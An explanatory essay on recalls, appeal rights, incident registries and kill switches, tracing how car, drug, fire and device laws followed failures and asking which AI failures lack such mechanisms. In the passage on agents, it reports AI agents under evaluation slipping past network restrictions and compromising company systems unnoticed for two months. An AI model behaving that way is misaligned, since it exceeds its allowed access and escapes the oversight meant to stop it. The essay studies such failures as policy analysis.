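# What Safety Mechanisms Reveal About Past Failures, and Which AI Failures Still Lack One

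## The four safety mechanisms and the failures they answer

A safety mechanism is a standing rule, office, procedure or device that lets someone record, stop, retrieve or contest a harmful product or decision. Four common kinds are recalls, appeal rights, incident registries and kill switches. Institutions usually adopt a mechanism after something has gone wrong, so its details often reflect the failure that prompted it. Studying old mechanisms can therefore help show which protections artificial intelligence (AI) systems have and which they still lack. The car recall is a good first case because the US Congress created it in two steps, in 1966 and 1974, and legislators recorded at each step what had gone wrong.

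### The car recall, clause by clause

A recall corrects or removes a product that users already have. Car recalls are now routine. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), processed 1,073 recalls in 2024, covering over 35 million vehicles and items of equipment, according to its *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates*. Auto Dealer Today's *Auto Recalls Sank Last Year* (2026) gives an industry count of 928 recalls and 27.4 million units for 2025.

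Carmakers ran recalls before any federal law required them. In 1966 Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who chaired a Senate inquiry into auto safety, demanded a list of all the cars that makers had asked dealers to call back for repair over six years. Time reported that the list showed 426 such campaigns since the 1960 model year. Many owners had never heard of them. Another Time article that year explained that makers often called cars in quietly and that dealers could be casual about telling owners.

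That spring General Motors recalled about 1.5 million Chevrolets because slush could jam the throttle and keep the car going after the driver let off the pedal. The company had reportedly told 6,500 dealers about defects in some of these models months earlier, without telling drivers. Senator Walter Mondale (1966), in *Fair Warning Act of 1966*, gave the Senate a list of similar cases. Chrysler had sent dealers a bulletin about a steering bracket that might need welding but made no attempt to reach owners. Buick dealers knew that the Roadmaster's engine could suck in the brake fluid and leave the driver with no brakes, but owners found out only if they brought the car in for service. Ford told some 30,000 owners by letter that a change in the rear suspension could improve the ride, but didn't mention that the car could go completely out of control if the suspension arm broke loose.

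Pressure for a traffic safety law already existed. The University of Delaware's account of the legislation cites an estimated 49,000 road deaths in 1965 and Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of putting style ahead of safety. The administration's bill set standards for new cars but did not cover defect reports. Congress added rules on them within months, and they read almost like a reply to Mondale's list. The US Congress's *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* (1966) required makers to notify the buyer as well as the dealer, by certified mail. The letter had to describe the defect clearly, evaluate the risk to traffic safety and state how to repair it, so a letter that mentioned only a smoother ride would not comply. Makers also had to send the government a copy of every defect notice that went to dealers, so senators would not have to ask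 for such a list again.

The 1966 Act required makers to notify owners of defects but not to pay for repairs. The Senate tried to add that requirement in 1969, but negotiators dropped the clause after the industry gave an assurance that makers would pay for all safety repairs anyway. Makers generally kept the promise, with two large exceptions, according to a 1973 Senate Commerce Committee report held in the same file as the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974). In 1971 NHTSA declared that the heaters in 1960–68 Chevrolet Corvairs leaked poisonous fumes into the cabin. The manufacturer refused to pay for repairs, which left 680,000 owners facing a charge of $150 to $200 each. Only 7.6 percent responded to the warning. When makers paid, about 75 percent of the owners who received a notice had the car inspected. Many Corvairs were old by then, and their owners may have cared less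 about any repair, but age alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

The other exception was Volkswagen, which in 1972 declined to pay for a faulty windshield wiper system on about 3.7 million cars. It had the names of 220,000 owners, or roughly 6 percent.

The US Congress's *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974) clearly reflect both episodes. Makers now had to repair the defect without charge, replace the vehicle, or refund the price less depreciation. They also had to write to the registered owner, using state records to find the address, and keep the name and address of every vehicle's first buyer. The duties to notify and to remedy remain in the US Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* and *Remedies for defects and noncompliance*.

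The new rule does not fit the Volkswagen recall perfectly. Congress exempted cars first sold more than eight years before the notice. The recall went back to 1949 models, so the rule would have given no free repair to anyone whose car was sold new before about November 1964. Legislators consider costs and opposition as well as accidents, and how reliably we can infer a past failure from a clause is a separate question.

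### Failure classes, gaps and the four functions

A failure class is a group of failures that share a cause and a path to harm, so that one mechanism could address them all. A sticking throttle, a weak steering bracket and a brake system that loses its fluid are different faults, but they belong to the same class because in each case the maker learned of the defect after the sale, while the owner could not see it and kept driving.

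A mechanism gap is a failure class for which at least one of four functions (record, stop, retrieve, contest) has no working mechanism. Corvair owners had a recall in 1971, for example, but it does not count as working because more than nine in ten of them did not respond to it.

Each of the four mechanisms serves one function, and each belongs to a different moment:

- An incident registry *records*: makers, operators or members of the public report failures and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) after they happen, in a common form, so that someone can later find the pattern.
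- A kill switch *stops*: an operator or supervisor uses a means prepared in advance to halt a running system quickly, while harm is under way or about to begin.
- A recall *retrieves*: a maker, on its own finding or a regulator's order, corrects or removes a product after release, once someone has found the defect and before it has hurt everyone it could.
- An appeal right *contests*: a person makes an institution explain, review and change a decision about them, after the decision and often while they are living with its effects.

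A circuit breaker is a kill switch that triggers automatically at a threshold fixed in advance, as when a stock exchange suspends trading after a steep fall. In *Who Can Say No?*, which collects fifty older mechanisms of control and relates them to AI, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) explain that fixing the threshold early lets people choose it while they are calm, so nobody has to decide in a panic.

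One function rarely makes up for the lack of another. By 2000 the United States had a mature system for retrieving cars, but it was weaker at recording defects, and a recall cannot begin until someone knows about the defect. Treads separated on Firestone tires fitted to Ford Explorers, and people died in the rollovers that followed. Congress then learned that Ford had already run tire replacement campaigns overseas, which US law did not require it to report. Congress passed a new statute, and NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) required manufacturers to start submitting early warning information.

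A single law can also serve several functions. The 1974 recall letter had to tell owners how to inform the government if a dealer failed to fix the car for free, so a mechanism for retrieval also gave owners a small right to contest.

### The parts of a mechanism

Every mechanism, including the car recall, has a trigger, a person with authority, a deadline, a duty and a penalty. The effects of past failures are clearest in these parts.

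The trigger is the event that starts the mechanism. In 1966 it was the maker's own finding, "in good faith", that a defect related to safety. This placed a lot of trust in the party with the most to lose. Mondale's original bill was stricter, covering defects that the maker knew of *or should have known of*. Congress also let the government trigger the mechanism with its own finding, based on tests, inspections or the dealer notices that makers now had to hand over.

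A cabinet member, at first the Secretary of Commerce, then had the authority to direct the maker to notify buyers, but had to hear the maker's side first. Rosenbacke and colleagues emphasise authority most. They argue that an organisation has control only if identifiable people can detect a serious problem, can intervene in time to change the outcome, and are held accountable if they fail to do so. They do not count the power to recommend a halt as control.

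Deadlines tend to start vague, and when one later becomes a number, it is a fair guess that someone had been stretching it. Mondale had asked for notice within 30 days, but Congress settled for "a reasonable time". By 1971 NHTSA wanted a report within five working days of a finding that a defect was safety-related. A letter by Carter (1971), in *FMVSR Interpretation*, records that the vehicle maker International Harvester asked for fifteen days instead. Under the 1974 amendments, a maker was presumed to have taken too long over a repair if it had not adequately fixed the car within 60 days of the owner bringing it in, unless the government granted an extension.

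The duty is what the responsible party must do. Because of the Corvair figures, the duty for cars grew from warning people to fixing the defect.

The penalty was the weak part. Congress set it at up to $1,000 per violation, with a cap of $400,000 for any related series, so a maker that kept silent about 400 cars risked the same fine as one that kept silent about a million. The 1974 amendments doubled the cap to $800,000, but repairs could cost far more. General Motors spent about $3 million fitting splash plates to its Chevrolets, according to Time, and repairing every Corvair heater would have cost at least $102 million at the prices quoted to owners. No maker would have paid for such a repair just to avoid the fine. The pressure had to come from elsewhere, including the federal courts, which could restrain violations.

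### What is different about AI systems

An AI model, as discussed here, is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters, or weights, that a developer sets by training it on data. A *hosted model* runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users reach it over the internet. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, copy and run. An *AI agent* is a system, usually built on a model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, without a person approving each one. Different parts of the car recall are hard to apply to each of these arrangements.

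An AI failure can affect many people at once because a single model can serve millions, and many companies build their own products on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, includes single points of failure among the risks of widespread deployment. A throttle jammed by slush endangered the people in and around one car, but a flaw in a shared model can reach every product built on it on the same day. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that when companies let such systems into their own decisions, the same wrong decision can repeat a million times before anyone notices.

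A hosted model is easier to retrieve than a car because the developer can replace it overnight for every user, without letters or dealer visits. But a defective car still exists after a recall, so an engineer can take it apart. Once a developer replaces a hosted model, the version that rejected someone's loan application last week may no longer be available to examine, unless somebody had a duty to keep it. Easy retrieval can therefore make it harder to record failures and contest decisions.

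Open weights, by contrast, are hard to recall because no register shows who holds copies. Volkswagen had a similar problem when it could name only 6 percent of its cars' owners, but Congress fixed that by making companies keep lists and consult state registers. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one, and each holder can make more copies. Rosenbacke and colleagues say the analogy with recalls fails for open weights. They add that once weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

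Agents mostly make the power to stop harder to use. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an agent as an instruction that keeps running after the person who gave it has moved on. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82 percent of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, though a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey and they treat the figure as rough. An incident at OpenAI, which they recount from a brief by a United Nations scientific panel, is stronger evidence. Between May and July 2026, agents under evaluation got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems and those of another firm, Hugging Face, with no human directing the individual steps. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, so a kill switch would have been of little use in the two months between.

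### Two questions

This raises the questions of which classes of AI failure lack a mechanism for one or more of the four functions, and whether anyone can foresee the missing mechanisms or will identify each one only after a failure like the Corvair's.

Most of the history supports waiting for observed harm before acting. Rosenbacke and colleagues find that almost all of their fifty mechanisms began as a single rule applied at a single point, and that institutions built them, watched them fail and rebuilt them to address the failure. They offer the fifty as illustrations and do not claim that what worked elsewhere will work for AI. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy need not wait for observed harm, since people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. They also repeat a warning from an international scientific report on AI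 safety that early measures based on thin evidence may turn out useless or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent.

The car recall gives some support to the hopeful side. In a 1959 case about the Buick Roadmaster's brakes, the Supreme Court of Michigan said that, on those facts, General Motors had a duty to take all reasonable means to warn the car's buyers. The main idea of the 1966 notice clause was therefore in a published judgment seven years before Congress enacted the clause.

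## How to infer a failure from a mechanism, and when the inference is wrong

The 1966 notice clause was easy to trace to its causes because Mondale had given the Senate a list of them. Most clauses have no such list, so we have to work backwards from the text. We first read four parts of the mechanism: the trigger, the deadline, the addressee (whoever must act or receive the warning) and the exceptions. For each part, we write down what must have gone wrong for someone to want it. We then check those guesses against the record of how the rule came about, such as the legislative history, an inquiry report or the preamble in which a regulator explains its reasons.

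Some parts of a mechanism are more informative than others. A trigger usually points to an event that people had missed or ignored. An addressee usually points to whoever could have prevented the harm or should have heard about it. A deadline suggests a past delay, though someone may only have feared one. Exceptions mostly show who objected to the mechanism.

The guesses are worth writing down before we read the record. We can imagine a plausible accident behind almost any clause, and once we know the history, it is hard to remember that we would have guessed something else.

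### A worked example: the 1938 drug law

The US *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) is still the basis of American drug regulation. Section 505 prohibited anyone from sending a "new drug" across state lines until an application to the Secretary of Agriculture had taken effect. The application had to include full reports of safety investigations, a full list of the drug's components, a description of how the firm made it, and specimens of the label. It took effect 60 days after filing unless the Secretary refused it or extended the wait, which he could do up to a total of 180 days. A firm could appeal a refusal in a federal district court.

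Suppose we know nothing else. The section applies when someone sells a drug that qualified experts do not generally recognise as safe for the use on its label, so someone probably sold a medicine before any competent person had judged it safe. The definition depends on the drug's composition, and the application must list every component, which suggests, more specifically, that the harm came from an ingredient other than the medicine itself. The section regulates whoever puts the drug on the market and gives doctors no duty of their own, so the fault was presumably a manufacturer's and had little to do with careless prescribing.

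The deadline does not fit this story, because it binds the government. If the Secretary does nothing, the drug goes on sale. People worried only about poisonous medicines would not have chosen that default, so it looks like the work of people who feared a slow or obstructive regulator. The exceptions don't suggest an accident either. A drug already covered by the 1906 law could stay on sale if its label made the same claims about its use, and experts could receive unapproved drugs for research. The exemption for older drugs could have been a concession to firms already selling them, or a way to spare the department many applications.

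*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes the disaster that preceded the Act. Sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, had been used safely for some time as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid form. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, normally used as antifreeze, and the company laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody tested whether it was poisonous, and no law required them to. The company sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

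The guesses about the trigger, the addressee and the ingredient were therefore right. Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* reports that the label did not even mention the solvent. It also gives some support to the guess about the deadline. In late 1937 Senator Royal Copeland introduced a separate bill that would have kept a new drug off the market until its packer held an official finding that it was "not unsafe". The final Act allowed a new drug to be sold if officials said nothing for 60 days. Throughout the campaign the industries had complained that the Secretary would become their "Czar", so fear of the regulator was already strong. This doesn't prove that the fear produced the 60-day rule, but it explains the rule better than the poisonings do.

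The Senate held hearings on the first version of the bill in December 1933, almost four years before the elixir deaths. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) includes these hearings among its sources. *Diethylene glycol*, a medical article on later poisonings with the same chemical, instead describes the Act as Congress's response to a health crisis.

Cavers, who had helped draft the bill, writes that there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. Copeland introduced the bill in June 1933, and Congress took its last vote five years and one day later. The Senate had already passed versions in 1935 and March 1937, and the House had passed one in 1936. The bill kept failing over who should control advertising, how often officials could seize a product, and how far courts could review the Secretary's decisions.

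The deaths led to one addition to this bill, the new-drug section. Cavers concedes that the disaster might well have happened even if Congress had enacted any of the earlier versions. Those versions would have let officials seize the elixir as a dangerous drug, but only once it was on sale. He calls himself a biased judge of the law, but this admission is easier to believe because it counts against his own draft.

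Other parts of the Act have different origins. The Act banned non-nutritive objects in confectionery because makers had been putting tiny toys in children's sweets, a real hazard that the 1906 law did not cover. The definition of a cosmetic excludes soap because soap makers worried that states would copy the definition into their cosmetics taxes. Coal-tar hair dyes could stay on sale with a warning about blindness, largely because their producers had lobbied against a power to ban harmful ingredients. Apple growers angry about limits on insecticide residue were behind a special procedure for challenging regulations in court, so it would be wrong to infer a past health disaster from that procedure.

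The case suggests two working rules. The inference should start from a single clause, since an Act may respond to dozens of complaints. We should also ask separately why a law passed when it did and why it contains what it does. The elixir explains much of the timing of the 1938 Act but only one section of its content.

A clause also doesn't prove that the failure has ended. *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines* describes poisonings in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia, which came to light in late 2022. More than 300 children died after taking cough syrups that contained high levels of diethylene glycol and a related chemical.

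### How much a mechanism should change our minds

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let F be the claim that a field, such as medicine or aviation, has suffered a certain kind of failure, and let M be the fact that it has a mechanism suited to that failure. P(F | M) means the probability of F given M. The rule is:

P(F | M) = P(M | F) × P(F) ÷ [P(M | F) × P(F) + P(M | not F) × P(not F)]

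The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 300 of 1,000 fields have suffered the failure, so the prior probability is 0.3. A field that has suffered the failure adopts the mechanism with probability 0.4, and a field that hasn't adopts it anyway with probability 0.1. Then 120 fields have the mechanism after a failure and 70 have it without one. If all we know about a field is that it has the mechanism, the probability that it suffered the failure is 120/190, or about 0.63.

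Now suppose that fields often copy mechanisms from one another, so the probability of having one without a failure rises from 0.1 to 0.35.

| | Copying is rare | Copying is common |
|---|---|---|
| Fields with a failure and a mechanism | 120 | 120 |
| Fields with a mechanism but no failure | 70 | 245 |
| Probability of a past failure, given a mechanism | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Probability of a past failure, given no mechanism | 0.22 | 0.28 |

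When copying is common, finding the mechanism raises the probability of a past failure only from 0.30 to 0.33. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two adoption probabilities, which is 4 when copying is rare and about 1.1 when it is common. If the ratio were 1, the mechanism would be no evidence of a failure.

A missing mechanism is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. In the bottom row, learning that a field has no mechanism lowers the probability that it suffered the failure only from 0.30 to 0.22, even when copying is rare. The drop is small because 180 of the 300 fields that suffer the failure in this example never adopt the mechanism.

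A mechanism's details can be much stronger evidence of a past failure than its existence. Many fields have some kind of approval procedure, but a demand for a full list of components is harder to explain unless a hidden ingredient had hurt someone. If such a demand appears with probability 0.2 in fields that have had that failure and 0.01 in fields that haven't, finding it raises the probability of the failure from the same prior of 0.3 to 0.90. We can't repeat this update for every clause, though, because the clauses may not be independent. If a legislator copied a whole section from elsewhere, its ten clauses amount to roughly one piece of evidence.

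How much we can infer from a mechanism also depends on the prior probability of the failure. By 1938 it was almost certain that someone in America had sold a harmful medicine, so we could learn almost nothing about that from an approval rule. The rule was useful only for working out what kind of harmful medicine it was and who was at fault.

### Other reasons a mechanism may exist

Copying is probably the most common rival explanation. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations in the same field become alike even when this does not make them more efficient. Governments and powerful partners push them towards the same forms, professionals with the same training bring the same ideas, and organisations that are unsure what to do imitate others that seem successful. This imitation is the most relevant cause for new technologies,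 where nobody yet knows which precautions work.

AI rules show many signs of borrowing from older safety rules. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes much of its structure from EU product safety law, including conformity assessments and the CE mark found on toys and appliances. Under the Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system should be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. EU machinery law had long required emergency stop devices as standard, for the obvious reason that a machine can crush a hand. The clause may still be a good idea for AI, but it is poor evidence that an AI system once kept running because people couldn't stop it.

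Proposals for AI also borrow freely from other fields. Rosenbacke and colleagues say their own design takes principles from banking and market governance. They also note that the United Nations panel on AI looked for remedies in incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, as used in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. Many AI mechanisms may therefore be evidence of failures in machinery, medicine or banking, and of a judgement that AI is similar enough to need the same treatment.

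When drafters copy a safety rule from another field, the parts they change or add are the best place to look for AI's own failures. The AI Act also calls for measures against "data poisoning", in which an attacker tampers with the data used to train a model, and against inputs designed to make a model err. The drafters could not have copied these requirements from a rule about lathes. Researchers had demonstrated such attacks on AI systems years earlier, so inferring a failure from the clause works reasonably well here, although many of the failures were caused deliberately in laboratories.

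A mechanism may also exist for display. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures to look legitimate, then carry on working much as before. Rosenbacke and colleagues use this argument to explain how a committee can have no influence or a supervisor can be independent only on paper. They recommend asking for a number, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge, and for a stop mechanism that somebody has used or tested.

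A mechanism adopted for display may still follow a real failure. A company that has just had a scandal has a strong reason to announce a new oversight committee, whether or not the committee will do anything. Knowing that a mechanism is for display therefore gives us more reason to doubt that it works than to doubt that something went wrong. Inferring a failure is a mistake mainly when an organisation copies such a mechanism from others without having had a scandal of its own.

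Firms may also want a rule because it hurts their competitors. Law and Libecap's *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* compares three explanations for the 1906 food and drug law: that it served the public, that it benefited producers, and that journalists and officials had their own reasons to promote it. The paper concludes that all three contributed. Some producers hoped regulation would give them an advantage over competitors, reformers wanted more certainty about what was in food and medicine, and the press and its allies in government strongly influenced the timing.

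Advantage to industry explains less of the 1938 Act. Cavers thought that some firms stood to gain from higher standards, but that the gains were too small to outweigh their fear of new burdens. Business got its way mostly in the Act's exceptions and limits, which is another reason to read exceptions as signs of lobbying.

Finally, people sometimes foresee a harm and write a rule before it happens, as the geneticists who met at Asilomar in 1975 tried to do. Foresight raises P(M | not F), as copying does. The text of a rule may look the same in both cases, so only the historical record can distinguish them.

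### Do disasters produce rules?

The probability that a failure leads to a mechanism has so far been an invented 0.4. Researchers have studied how disasters affect policy, and their results differ partly because some start from disasters and others start from policy changes.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied the effects of what he calls focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare, harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States, using evidence such as testimony to Congress to see what people discussed afterwards. Disasters drew attention, but the effect depended heavily on who was ready to use that attention. After earthquakes, an organised community of scientists and engineers pressed for ways to reduce future damage. No comparable group existed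 for hurricanes at the time, and Congress talked more about relief. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), he added that a burst of attention, or even a new law, does not show that anyone has learned what caused the event.

Daniel Nohrstedt and colleagues (2021) tested the relationship on a much larger scale in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*. For 85 countries over eight years, they compared how often natural hazards struck and how severe they were, counting deaths, economic losses and people affected, with changes in policies to reduce disaster risk. After allowing for income, the type of hazard and the quality of each country's initial policies, they found that countries with more frequent or more severe disasters generally did not improve their policies more than others.

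This finding is a serious problem for the idea that rules follow disasters, though it doesn't refute it. The policy scores came from governments' own reports and measured broad progress, so one precisely worded new rule might barely change them. Eight years is also a short time when a law may take five years to pass. And unlike a defective drug, a flood has no manufacturer whom a legislature can order to stop, and many countries expect floods. Still, the finding suggests that we shouldn't assume P(M | F) is high just because famous examples come to mind easily.

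British fire law seems at first to show the opposite. Ewen, in *Why red tape saves lives*, traces a series of laws, each of which followed a fatal fire:

- Eight women died at Eastwood Mills in Keighley in 1956, after blocked exits slowed their escape. A 1959 Act made exits, alarms and fire-fighting equipment compulsory in all factories.
- Eleven people died at Henderson's department store in Liverpool in 1960. In 1963 Parliament extended the factory rules to shops, offices and railway premises.
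- Nineteen people died in 1961 at a Bolton nightclub above a workshop. The fire brigade had already called its escape route "totally inadequate" but had no power to act. The government then amended a licensing bill to let brigades enter such premises and enforce a suitable means of escape.

The inference procedure would work very well here. The factory clause on exits implies that an exit was blocked, and the licensing clause implies that a brigade could see the danger but do nothing about it. In 1962 a government committee complained that fire law had grown piecemeal in response to major disasters, and it recommended a comprehensive law.

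Civil servants drafted a bill in 1964, but governments repeatedly put it off. On Boxing Day 1969, a fire that started in a faulty television killed 11 guests at the Rose and Crown Hotel in Saffron Walden. The Fire Precautions Act followed in 1971, and the first order under it covered hotels and boarding houses. As with the 1938 drug law, the disaster helps to explain the timing, but the plan was older. Officials had identified hotels as a high priority seven years before the fire.

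Ewen starts from laws and looks back, so every case in the series ends in a law. The match between failures and rules is much worse if we start from deaths instead. More than three-quarters of fire deaths in Britain happened in homes, but someone who knew only the laws would conclude that most happened at work or in hotels. In the second half of the 1960s only 3.4 percent happened in workplaces, although that figure may partly reflect the new factory laws. Children playing with matches, dropped cigarettes and faulty electrical goods killed people in ones and twos, and the public thought that householders should look after themselves.

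The statute book was therefore a fair guide to fires that killed many people in one place, but a bad guide to fire deaths as a whole. AI safety mechanisms could reflect the same bias, because a single dramatic incident is more likely to produce a mechanism than many small wrongs that each affect one person, such as mistaken refusals of credit.

Fire law also shows why a missing rule is weak evidence that none was needed. The 1962 committee had given 80,000 blocks of flats a lower priority, to be dealt with when circumstances allowed. In 2017 the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people. Rules can also disappear. In 2005 the government replaced the 1971 Act with a system in which employers and landlords assess their own risks. A researcher who looked only at current law would miss the earlier inspection regime and might wrongly conclude that nobody had ever needed it.

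### Do the rules fit the disaster?

Even a rule that clearly follows a disaster may have little to do with its cause. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued this in 2005 about the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Act stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited and required audit committees to consist of independent directors. Romano compared these requirements with the research available at the time. Most of the studies she reviewed found no link between auditors' other services and worse audits, and she found little evidence that fully independent committees would improve performance. Advocates had been promoting many of the ideas for years, and the crisis gave them a chance to make those ideas law.

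Romano later argued more generally that financial legislation tends to come in a crisis, when legislators know least about what went wrong. She says they adopt whatever proposals are already available, and that the resulting laws are hard to repeal. She therefore recommends that such laws expire after a few years unless legislators review and renew them.

If she is right, the inference from clause to failure is doubtful, because a fact that fits the clause need not have caused the collapse. The ban on selling other services implies that a client could buy an auditor with consulting fees, and Enron's auditor did earn large fees from Enron. A reader who followed the procedure would be satisfied with that match. The check against the record therefore has to include evidence on causes as well as speeches by legislators, who may sincerely believe an explanation that later research does not support.

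Robert Prentice and David Spence replied to Romano in 2007 that the research was more favourable to Sarbanes–Oxley than she had allowed. John Coffee disputes her conclusion in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He argues that in normal times the financial industry can block almost any reform, because it is organised and attentive while investors are scattered and inattentive. A crisis briefly reverses this, so legislators who wait for calm and better evidence will usually get no law at all. He also distrusts automatic expiry, because the industry would only have to prevent renewal once the public had lost interest.

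The histories of the drug and fire laws support Coffee on the politics. Opponents held up the drug bill for over four years before the elixir, and the fire bill was shelved for five years before Saffron Walden. The same histories give Romano mixed support. Most of the 1938 Act had been drafted before the crisis, but the new-drug section had not, and it addressed the problem well. Legislators wrote it within months, with a good understanding of what had happened. It probably helped that the cause was simple. A chemist had used a poisonous solvent, and an animal test would have shown that it was poisonous. The causes of a financial collapse are harder to agree on, and AI failures could have either simple causes or disputed ones.

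The next major American drug law fits Romano's description better. The US Congress passed *Public Law 87-781* (1962) after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. The law required evidence that new drugs were effective as well as safe, but thalidomide's harm did not come from a lack of effectiveness. *Part III* of the US Food and Drug Administration's official history explains that the law came largely from hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver had held. The effectiveness requirement does point to a failure, since firms had long sold medicines that did not work, but that failure isn't what got the law passed. The requirement was still sensible for many people, which shows that a poor match with the crisis does not make a law bad.

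Thalidomide shows another way the inference can go wrong, because the US regulator never approved the drug for sale and most of the harm happened abroad. *Policy Shock* (2017), a collection edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, has similar examples. It compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in several countries and finds no standard reaction. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government broke up the agency that had both promoted and policed offshore drilling. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors, while France kept most of its own running.

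Someone who inferred a reactor accident in Germany from the German decision would have the wrong country, and it would also be a mistake to conclude from French policy that no accident had happened. Governments respond to what they think an event means for them, which depends on their existing institutions and on which groups were already pressing for change. One AI model may serve many countries, so the failure behind a national AI rule may well have happened abroad.

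### What a catalogue of mechanisms can show

The October 2026 catalogue by Rosenbacke and colleagues lists fifty items, from the football referee and the Roman veto to stock exchange circuit breakers. Working out how each one started might seem a direct way to measure P(F | M), or how often mechanisms follow failures.

The fifty mechanisms are not a fair sample. The authors chose them to illustrate principles they already held, such as independent scrutiny and the power to halt, and ranked them by how well known they thought each one was. Famous mechanisms are likely to have dramatic origins, which would inflate an estimate of how often mechanisms follow failures. The table gives the idea behind each mechanism and a reference, but has no column for what happened before its adoption. A few entries mention this. For example, the co-pilot's duty to challenge a captain follows the 1977 collision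 at Tenerife, where a junior officer had doubts and did not insist. Most entries don't give an origin, so the table can't confirm even the paper's claim that almost all of the mechanisms began as a single rule.

The items on the list also differ in kind. The Boeing 737 MAX is a failure of oversight, not a mechanism. Falsifiability is a principle in the philosophy of science, and Ulysses, who had himself tied to a mast, is a character in a poem. This mix is fine in a list the authors offer only as illustration, but it rules out counting the items. The authors also disclose that three of them work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper recommends, which is a reason for someone else to choose the sample.

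A list like this can still show that an arrangement is possible, since one genuine case is enough. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect missile sites from 1987, which disproves the claim that rivals never allow such checks. The list is also a good source of guesses to test. Someone who finds a two-person rule in an AI company could look up how nuclear forces came to use one, and then ask whether the company had a similar problem.

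To estimate how often mechanisms follow failures, a researcher would have to choose the sample by a rule fixed in advance, such as every safety regulation one agency issued over twenty years, and then record the origin of each. That sample would still leave out failures that never led to a mechanism. Finding those would take a separate search, starting from accident reports, complaints and court cases.

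## Recalls: retrieving a defective product

A car recall relies on owners driving their cars to a dealer, but a medical device may be implanted in a patient, and removing it can be more dangerous than leaving it in. US rules for recalling devices are therefore more detailed than those for cars, and they divide a recall into steps that we can compare with past failures one at a time.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices as well as drugs, has three sets of rules for recalls. *21 CFR Part 7* gives guidance on recalls that companies start voluntarily. Part 806, eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*, requires companies to report those actions to the agency. *21 CFR Part 810* covers recalls that the agency orders. Together they describe seven steps: detection, health hazard evaluation, classification, notice, correction or removal, effectiveness checks and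 termination.

### The Dalkon Shield and the Björk-Shiley valve

The Dalkon Shield was a contraceptive device that doctors placed in the uterus. The A.H. Robins Company began selling it to American women in 1971 without federal review, and doctors had implanted about 2.2 million by 1974. Research then found a pregnancy rate of 4.7 percent, far above the rate the company advertised, and women who became pregnant while wearing the device risked fatal infections. Robins stopped selling it in the United States in mid-1974, months after learning of the hazards. The company waited until 1984 to run a national campaign urging women who still had the device to have it removed at Robins's expense.

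In 1976 Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments, which introduced reports of adverse events and let the FDA ban a device, according to an FDA timeline. As with the 1938 drug law, the disaster, in this case the Dalkon Shield, seems to explain the law's timing better than its content. Tarver (2026), who directs the FDA's device centre, writes in *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments* that concern about the Dalkon Shield spurred interest in legislation. But Tarver also describes device bills going back to 1962 and traces the law's three risk classes to a government study committee. The trade magazine MD+DI goes further, arguing that no disaster started the law and that the Dalkon Shield controversy broke out late in the drafting.

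The Björk-Shiley artificial heart valve exposed a gap in the 1976 law. About 40,000 Americans received the valve between 1979 and 1986, and the struts that held it in place could break. Its maker, Shiley, had reported 389 fractures and 248 deaths by January 1990, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Medical Devices* (1998). Shiley withdrew the valve in 1986, five years after the first reports of fractures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Cautious on Heart Valve Implant Tester* (1990).

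In December 1990 Shiley set out to warn roughly 23,000 people who had one of its valves. It had given hospitals registration cards for recording patients' names, but hospitals had returned fewer than half. By the following November, after letters, phone calls to doctors and newspaper announcements, the company had confirmed the locations of only about 14,000 patients. Vitek, which made a jaw implant that tended to break apart, had kept no record of patients. It went bankrupt in June 1990 and the trustee refused to notify anyone, so the FDA ran and paid for the notification.

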